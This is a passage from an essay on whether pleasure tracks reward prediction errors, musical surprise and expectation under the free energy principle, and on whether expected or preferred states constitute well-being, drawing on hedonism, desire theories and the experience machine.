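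Students felt worse about gaining 5 cents when they had just missed out on $2 than when they had just avoided losing $2. The amount in the box was unrelated to which image was better, but students were less likely to choose an image again if its result had come when the box showed a gain. In this experiment, past feelings had a larger standardised effect on choice than past money (0.51 against 0.29). When Parr and colleagues removed the effect of feelings from their model, it no longer reproduced this tendency.

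*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar effect of mood. People played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played another set with similar odds. Among those who described themselves as emotionally unstable, winners later preferred the machines played after the win, while losers preferred those played before the loss. Eldar and colleagues think this bias is often useful. An animal that finds more fruit than it expected on several trees may be right to raise its expectations of the whole orchard, and a good mood speeds this up by making each new fruit seem better than it is.

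These experiments support the claim that pleasure influences what people do, but not that only pleasure does, because in Parr and colleagues' experiments money affected choices even after the researchers accounted for feelings. A hedonist could reply that people want money for the pleasures it will buy later.

The students may instead have judged each result by comparing it with the amount in the box, and this judgement may have produced both their ratings and their later choices. Cabanac's cold chamber study faced the same problem. Parr and colleagues answer that such a judgement is itself part of an emotional response. That is a reasonable use of "emotional", but it means the experiment doesn't show that the felt pleasantness of a result changed anyone's choice. The students also rated their feelings after every trial, which may have led them to rely on those feelings more than usual. The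 stakes were a few cents or dollars, so the results may not apply to decisions about jobs or marriages.

### Liking what is predictable

Money has value whether or not anyone predicts it, so a better test of whether prediction itself is pleasant would use things that people have no other reason to like. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* (Trapp, Guitart-Masip and Schröger, 2022) reviews several such experiments. In one, people saw unfamiliar shapes, some of which regularly appeared with particular partners while others appeared with random ones. When asked later which shapes they preferred, people tended to choose those with regular partners. They had seen both kinds equally often, so familiarity alone can't explain the preference. In another, people searched for a target among distractors, and they preferred the layouts that had helped them predict where it was.

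People also rate more typical faces as more attractive and positive. This could be because typical faces are easier to predict, but they may also be easier to process or more familiar. Some theorists use predictability to explain the appeal of symmetry and sharp images too.

Another experiment makes it less clear that people enjoy correct predictions. Participants saw a series of images, some of which reliably predicted others. They liked the predictive images more than both random images and the images that were predicted. If a fulfilled prediction were pleasant in itself, participants should have liked the predicted images at least as much as the predictive ones. People may instead like whatever gives them useful information.

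The music theorist David Huron goes further, holding that confirmed expectations generally feel good "even when the expected outcome is bad" (quoted in beim Graben's 2025 paper *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal*). The gambling results suggest that any such pleasure is small. With the invented weights from earlier, losing £3 still lowers happiness by 14.4 points if the chance of losing was 80 per cent, compared with 21.6 points if it was 20 per cent.

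Trapp and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing reward prediction errors from perceptual ones. A reward can be better or worse than expected, but a perception can only match a prediction or not. Perceptual errors may therefore be unpleasant even though some reward prediction errors are pleasant. This would reconcile the experiments on shapes with those on gambling, but it doesn't fit music, where people often enjoy perceptual surprises.

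### Surprise in music

Each chord in a piece of music creates expectations about the next, usually with no money at stake. In *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure*, Cheung and colleagues (2019) used a computer model to estimate how uncertain listeners would be before each chord and how surprising the chord would be. The model covered about 80,000 chords from pop songs, according to beim Graben. Listeners enjoyed a chord most when it surprised them after they had been fairly certain what would come next, or when they had been uncertain and it did not surprise them.

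Uncertainty is the entropy of the possible next chords, and surprise is the surprisal of the chord that follows. In a predictable passage, for example, one chord might have a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, while in an unpredictable passage one chord might have a probability of 0.4 and six others 0.1 each.

| Chord | Entropy beforehand | Surprisal | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely chord, predictable passage | 0.33 nats | 0.11 nats | Lower |
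| Unlikely chord, predictable passage | 0.33 nats | 2.30 nats | Higher |
| Likely chord, unpredictable passage | 1.75 nats | 0.92 nats | Higher |
| Unlikely chord, unpredictable passage | 1.75 nats | 2.30 nats | Lower |

The two unlikely chords have the same surprisal, but listeners enjoy one more than the other, so pleasure doesn't depend on surprisal alone. The theory that people feel good when they reduce errors faster than they expected fits these results a little better. It explains why listeners enjoy the likely chord in the unpredictable passage, which has a surprisal of only 0.92 nats when they can expect about 1.75. But it doesn't explain why they also enjoy the unlikely chord in the predictable passage, which has a surprisal of 2.30 nats when they can expect 0.33.

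*Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* (Gold, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in whole melodies, as did a 2019 study by Gold's group. In the 2023 study, twenty-four people used a joystick to rate 50 half-minute melodies as they listened. They preferred melodies that combined high uncertainty with low surprise, or low uncertainty with high surprise. The 2019 study also found that people liked moderately complex melodies more than very simple or very complex ones, even after several hearings.

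Gold and colleagues think listeners enjoy learning. When listeners are uncertain, a note they predicted confirms their guess, and when they are confident, a surprising note shows them that they still have something to learn. This explains both peaks better than a simple liking for accurate predictions does. Gold and colleagues also cite evidence that people and other animals will give up money or food for information they can't use, such as the answers to trivia questions. This evidence supports the assumption in expected free energy that creatures value information for its own sake, though reward theorists can accommodate the evidence too.

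*Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness*, a study of three pieces of music, linked surprises with both rises and falls in pleasantness. Hansen, Dietz and Vuust (2017), in *Predictions and the brain*, warn against confusing a listener's prediction of the next chord with a prediction of how much they will like it. A jarring wrong note and a beautiful change of key can be equally improbable, and only a prediction of liking distinguishes them. In another 2019 experiment by Gold's group, people learned which colours to choose to make a piece of music end pleasantly. Their errors in predicting how pleasant the ending would be worked much like errors in predicting monetary rewards.

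### What would count against the expectation account

An unexpected win is improbable under the forecast but probable under a prior preference for winning. Suppose the prior preference assigns a probability of 0.9 to winning and 0.1 to losing. Before a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of success, the expected surprisal under this preference is 1.86 nats. A win lowers it by about 1.76 nats, to 0.11, while a loss raises it by 0.44. A theory that identifies pleasure with a fall in surprisal under the prior preference can therefore explain why the win feels so good.

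These changes equal reward prediction errors, because log preferences differ from rewards only by a constant, which cancels out here. If winning has a reward of 2.20 and losing has a reward of 0, the expected reward is 0.44, and a win exceeds it by 1.76. Evidence that happiness follows reward prediction errors therefore can't favour one account over the other. It counts only against theories that base pleasure on how well people forecast what happens.

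The separate effect of reward is harder for rate theories to explain. If pleasure were only a fall in surprisal, a fully expected reward should give no pleasure when it arrived. Parr and colleagues found that reward mattered even after they accounted for prediction errors, especially when they asked how a result made people feel. This is another reason to let pleasure depend on the level of surprisal as well as its rate of change.

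The car races raise a different difficulty for the view that a single prior preference both guides choices and determines pleasure. People took the size of the prize into account when choosing a car, but it did little to explain how happy they were afterwards. On this view, a preference strong enough to change people's bets should also have changed their feelings. A hedonist, by contrast, can say that people wrongly expected bigger prizes to feel better.

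People's happiness also depends on what others win. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) had 47 people see a partner's gambling results, which were either the same as their own or different. Unequal results made them less happy on average, even when they did better than their partner. An expectation theorist could explain this with a prior preference for equality, and could explain counterfactual comparisons with a prior preference for having chosen well. Both preferences are plausible, but adding one for each new finding would bring back Chomsky's objection.

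To avoid this, a theorist could again estimate preferences in one task and use them in another, this time to predict feelings. The 2016 experiment suggests that this is feasible, because participants' feelings predicted their choices in a separate game, where they privately decided how much of a few pounds to give to another player. Those who had been happier when their partner won gave away 30 per cent on average, and those who had been happier when their partner lost gave 10 per cent. If preferences estimated from choices like these failed to predict how people felt about unequal winnings, that would count against the claim that the same prior preferences explain both choices and feelings.

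## Whether an expected state is good for the one who is in it

Even if the same prior preferences explained both what people choose and how they feel afterwards, it wouldn't follow that people are better off when they get what they prefer. That is a question about well-being, which philosophers define as what is ultimately good for someone, as opposed to what is useful as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of value using the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting.

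### Pleasure as the only benefit

Hedonists about well-being hold that a life goes well for the person living it to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Their best argument has two premises. The first, known as the experience requirement, is that nothing benefits or harms people unless it affects what their lives are like for them. Suppose a novelist's book succeeds greatly on a distant island, but neither the news nor the royalties reach her. Many people would say her life is no better for it. The second premise is that an experience is good or bad for someone only because it is pleasant or unpleasant. This premise is easier to doubt. A widow's grief at a funeral is painful, but she may think she would be worse off feeling nothing. Some philosophers accept the first premise but reject the second.

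Another objection to hedonism is that it implies a long enough life of faint pleasure is better than a human life. Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. Suppose a person gets 100 units of net pleasure a year for 80 years, while an oyster gets 0.01 units a year. The person's total is 8,000, which the oyster would overtake after 800,000 years. Some hedonists accept that the oyster's life would then be better, but many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. Mill agreed with them, because he thought some pleasures were higher in quality than others. But if a pleasure is worth more because it is noble, then pleasantness isn't all that matters.

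The best-known objection is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine would give its users whatever experiences they most valued for the rest of their lives, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. They wouldn't know they were in it, and it would never break down. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things as well as experience doing them. If he is right that users would be worse off than people who really did those things, well-being depends on more than experience. Hawkins (2016) notes in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that many philosophers think the example refutes every theory on which only mental states matter, but thinks its implications are more complicated.

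Hedonists can improve the machine so that users make real choices and meet one another in a shared virtual world, but many people would still refuse to enter it. Hedonists can also say that really writing a novel is a different experience from seeming to write one, even if nobody could tell the difference from the inside. But then facts that people are unaware of affect the value of their experiences, and it's unclear why such facts couldn't affect their well-being directly.

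The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends a third reply to Nozick's experience machine objection. People who consciously aim at pleasure usually get less of it than people who lose themselves in books or games. Hedonists therefore have reason to want people to value real achievements for their own sake, and people who do will dislike the machine even if hedonism is true. This reply weakens Nozick's objection without adding support for hedonism. A critic could explain away the experience requirement in the same way, since people mostly notice benefits they have felt.

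### Three cases of expectation

The simplest expectation account of well-being would be that a state is good for a creature to the extent that the creature's model makes it probable. Friston offered his equation for value to explain behaviour, but some writers in his tradition come close to this claim about well-being. Kiverstein and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, according to the free energy principle, unsurprising states are "highly valued". In *How mood tunes prediction* (2020), Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld say that free energy measures how well or badly an organism is doing in its environment.

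The experience machine is a problem for this account too. Friston defines value in terms of what a creature observes, and the machine can supply whatever observations its user's model makes most probable. A theorist could avoid this by applying the preferences in the model to the world instead of to observations. A user who prefers to have written a novel, but only seems to have written one, would then be badly off even if they never found out.

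Whether an expected state is good for the person in it also depends heavily on whether "expected" refers to a forecast or a prior preference. The table gives invented figures for three people. On the expectation account, lower surprisal means the person is better off.

| Person and state | Forecast probability | Preferred probability | Surprisal by forecast | Surprisal by preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
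| Depressed man who fails | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 nats | 2.30 nats |
| Captive who is still confined | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 nats | 2.30 nats |
| Patient whose tumour is harmless | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.61 nats | 0.01 nats |

If "expected" means "forecast", a depressed man who predicts failure and then fails is doing well, and he would do better as his illness became more entrenched. According to *How mood tunes prediction*, depression can begin with expectations that are too optimistic and too rigid. A child may expect loving parents, be abused instead, and find that nothing they do makes any difference. Such people eventually expect to do badly and look for evidence that confirms it. Davey and Badcock (2025), in *Disorder at the Synapse*, describe depression as uncertainty about one's ability to predict and respond to other people, combined with high confidence in that uncertainty. They say this state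 reinforces itself and resists updating. All these researchers regard depression as an illness, so they can't be measuring well-being by how accurate a person's forecasts are.

Prior preferences give a better answer, that the man is badly off because he fails and would prefer to succeed. They also help answer an objection, reported by Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, that depressed people are underconfident rather than too optimistic. The child can have a prior preference for loving care and still forecast abuse.

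But depression can also weaken preferences. *How mood tunes prediction* quotes the writer Andrew Solomon on his own depression: "You cannot gain pleasure from anything". Suppose the man stops caring whether he succeeds, so that his prior preference gives success and failure a probability of 0.5 each. The surprisal of failure then falls from 2.30 to 0.69 nats, so his indifference counts as an improvement. A hedonist can say that he is badly off because he feels terrible. A steadier emotional life is not always better either. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, people with more symptoms specific to depression reported happiness that varied less, apparently because they responded less to reward prediction errors.

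The same problem arises for the captive if her preferences adapt. Suppose she learns them by counting, like the simulated agents that came to prefer a hole in the ice. She starts with the equivalent of nine years of freedom and one of confinement. After 20 more years of confinement, her preferred probability of being confined is 21/30, or 0.7, and its surprisal has fallen from 2.30 to 0.36 nats. By this measure she is much better off, although she is still confined.

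An expectation theorist could reply that some preferences, perhaps for company and room to move, are innate and don't adapt. This is plausible, and researchers could look for them by studying how animals behave when they first have a choice. The captive is also a problem for hedonists. If she has become truly content, they have to say that her days are now as good for her as those of an equally contented free person. But they can still say that confinement harmed her if she would have enjoyed a free life more.

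The patient in the third row thought she probably had cancer and learns that she doesn't. If we judge outcomes by her forecast, the harmless tumour is worse for her than cancer, which would have had a surprisal of only 0.22 nats. If we judge them by her prior preference, the harmless tumour is better, which is the right answer. Prior preferences are less helpful with surprises that nobody wanted beforehand. Suppose a man who has never cared for music takes shelter from the rain in a concert hall, and a string quartet overwhelms him. He had neither forecast this nor preferred it. Information gain might explain why the first hearing was good for him, but it doesn't easily explain why he goes back many times to hear the same piece.

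### Managing uncertainty well

Mark Miller, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld have a more promising view, on which well-being depends less on being in an expected state than on managing uncertainty well over time. *How mood tunes prediction* gives the example of a student who expects As at university but gets Cs. Feeling bad leads the student to lower their expectations and try new ways of studying. Small improvements then exceed those expectations, which lifts the student's mood. A depressed person doesn't make this adjustment, and so keeps falling short of their expectations.

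Mauro (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being*, summarises the wider theory of Miller and his colleagues. Good feelings raise a person's confidence in what they are doing, and bad feelings lower it, which leads them to look for something else to do. People are mentally healthy when their confidence adjusts flexibly. In addiction, their confidence narrows to a single course of action. The drug reduces prediction error quickly, while other ways of living lose their influence. Sustained well-being requires "metastable attunement", in which people are settled enough to act effectively but can still change when their circumstances do.

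Mauro connects this to the philosopher Georges Canguilhem's idea that health is the ability to set new norms of living when the old ones no longer work. Playful people are good at this because they seek out errors they can learn from. Watching horror films, for example, may teach someone that fear is a signal they don't have to act on.

This view handles the three cases better than the simple account. The depressed man is stuck, the captive may have lost the ability to live any other way, and the concertgoer has room in his life for something new. But managing uncertainty well seems to be mainly a means to a good life. A refugee may cope very well with years of war and still have a much worse time than a less adaptable person in a quiet village. An experience machine could also supply an endless series of challenges, each just within the user's ability.

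Mauro also tries to explain why people tend to like the conditions they usually meet. According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences tends to cluster around its average. Mauro infers that moderate conditions are the most common, so bodies are tuned to them and find them pleasant. This may be true of temperature or noise. But the theorem shows only which conditions are common, and common conditions can be bad for people, as hunger is during a famine.

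### Preferences and desires

On a desire-satisfaction theory, a person's well-being consists in getting what they desire. The experience machine is one reason to hold such a theory, since its users want to write a novel and never do. If prior preferences are effectively desires, an expectation account based on them is close to a desire theory and has many of the same problems.

One of these is Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug. It is free, always available and gives no pleasure, but anyone who takes it wakes every morning with a strong desire for more and suffers without it. If well-being were the total amount of satisfied desire, becoming addicted would add 365 satisfied desires a year. An expectation theorist who added up fulfilled preferences would get the same result. Desire theorists can answer that desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict,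 matter more. Expectation theorists can say something similar about what Mauro calls "identity-level priors", which concern who a person is and what they live for.

A second problem is ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He is free to leave and become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what either would be like, even though he might have been better off outside. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed. But John Rawls imagined a brilliant, well-informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers think counting grass would be the best life for her, while others think the example shows that desire theories are wrong.

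The two kinds of theory differ over whose preferences count. Desires belong to a person, but a prior preference may belong only to the system that regulates the person's blood sugar. On the third day of a religious fast, that system has a prior preference for food, while the person wants to continue fasting. An expectation theorist has to decide which preference determines the person's well-being, and the mathematics of active inference doesn't settle it.

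Aristotle raised a deeper objection, that people desire things because they think them good, not the other way round. This objection is at least as strong against the expectation account. The woman with chronic back pain thinks relief would be good, but not because her nervous system gives it a high probability. Natural selection can also produce prior preferences that are bad for the creature that has them, and the male funnel-web spider's preference for leaving his den may be an example.

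### Whether the free energy principle yields norms

Some theorists think the free energy principle itself determines what is good for a creature. *How mood tunes prediction* describes it as stating how a living system should act to stay viable. But Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, report that people have also called it a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, points out that the founding papers often use phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". If the principle only describes things that persist as if they had goals, it can't show that they ought to persist.

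Defenders can reply that a creature's own model sets a standard that the creature may fail to meet. In *How mood tunes prediction*, the standard is an optimal relation to the environment, and the organism senses how far it is from that relation. But the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose work anticipated this approach, thought that a pendulum coming to rest selects its equilibrium in much the same sense as an adapting organism does. *Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) argues that the free energy principle likewise fails to distinguish pendulums from people. Its supporters must then either treat goals as a convenient fiction or attribute them to almost everything.

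Nave's main example is the control centre for Britain's electricity grid, which keeps the power lines at 400 kilovolts by forecasting demand and calling on reserves. The centre runs on the electricity it regulates, so if it fails for long enough, it shuts down. Suppose a storm is coming and the centre forecasts a blackout. The blackout is expected if "expected" means forecast, but not if it means matching the 400-kilovolt target. The second meaning explains why the centre calls on its reserves, but neither shows that a blackout would be bad for the centre itself.

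Nave thinks a bacterium differs from the control centre because its membrane and enzymes break down unless its own activity keeps rebuilding them. If the power fails, the control centre's wires and transistors stay intact, and it can start again when the power returns. Nave concludes that only systems that must keep rebuilding themselves have their own existence as a goal.

This difference explains why a bacterium has to keep working to exist, but it doesn't show that existing is good for the bacterium. A person in incurable agony also depends on constant metabolic activity, and most theorists of well-being would say that such a life can be worse for the person than no life at all. If they are right, neither persistence nor self-maintenance is enough for well-being.

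### Which beings can be better or worse off

If hedonism is true, only beings that can feel pleasure or pain can be better or worse off. So nothing is good or bad for a bacterium unless it has feelings, even if it maintains itself. Hedonists can still disagree about which beings have feelings. Balduzzi, for example, denies that language models do, because they don't sustain themselves.

A simple expectation account covers far more, because anything with a model and a target would have well-being. That would include the simulated bird that learned to avoid pipes, and arguably the control centre. Desire theories fall in between, and how much they cover depends on whether desires must be conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think one account of well-being applies to every being whose life can go well or badly, including other animals and perhaps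 AI systems. Some prefer separate accounts, such as one for humans and another for other animals.

Consciousness matters most to this question when a body is doing well but the person is unconscious. Suppose a patient will never regain consciousness, but a saline drip keeps her body in the states that its model makes probable. On the simple expectation account, the drip benefits her. A hedonist would say that it does not benefit her, though it may comfort her family. The expectation account also implies that wiping a kitchen counter with bleach harms millions of bacteria. A theorist could accept this and add that the harm to each is tiny, but would then have to explain why, since each bacterium loses everything its model makes probable.

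An expectation theorist could instead count only the preferences of conscious beings. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld suggest a different approach, on which a system has an "inner life" if it regulates its behaviour by its sense of how well it is faring. By that standard, even the slot-machine program might have one. To exclude it, a theorist could require that faring badly also feels bad, but then it is hard to see why the surprisal, rather than the feeling, would be what is bad for the creature.
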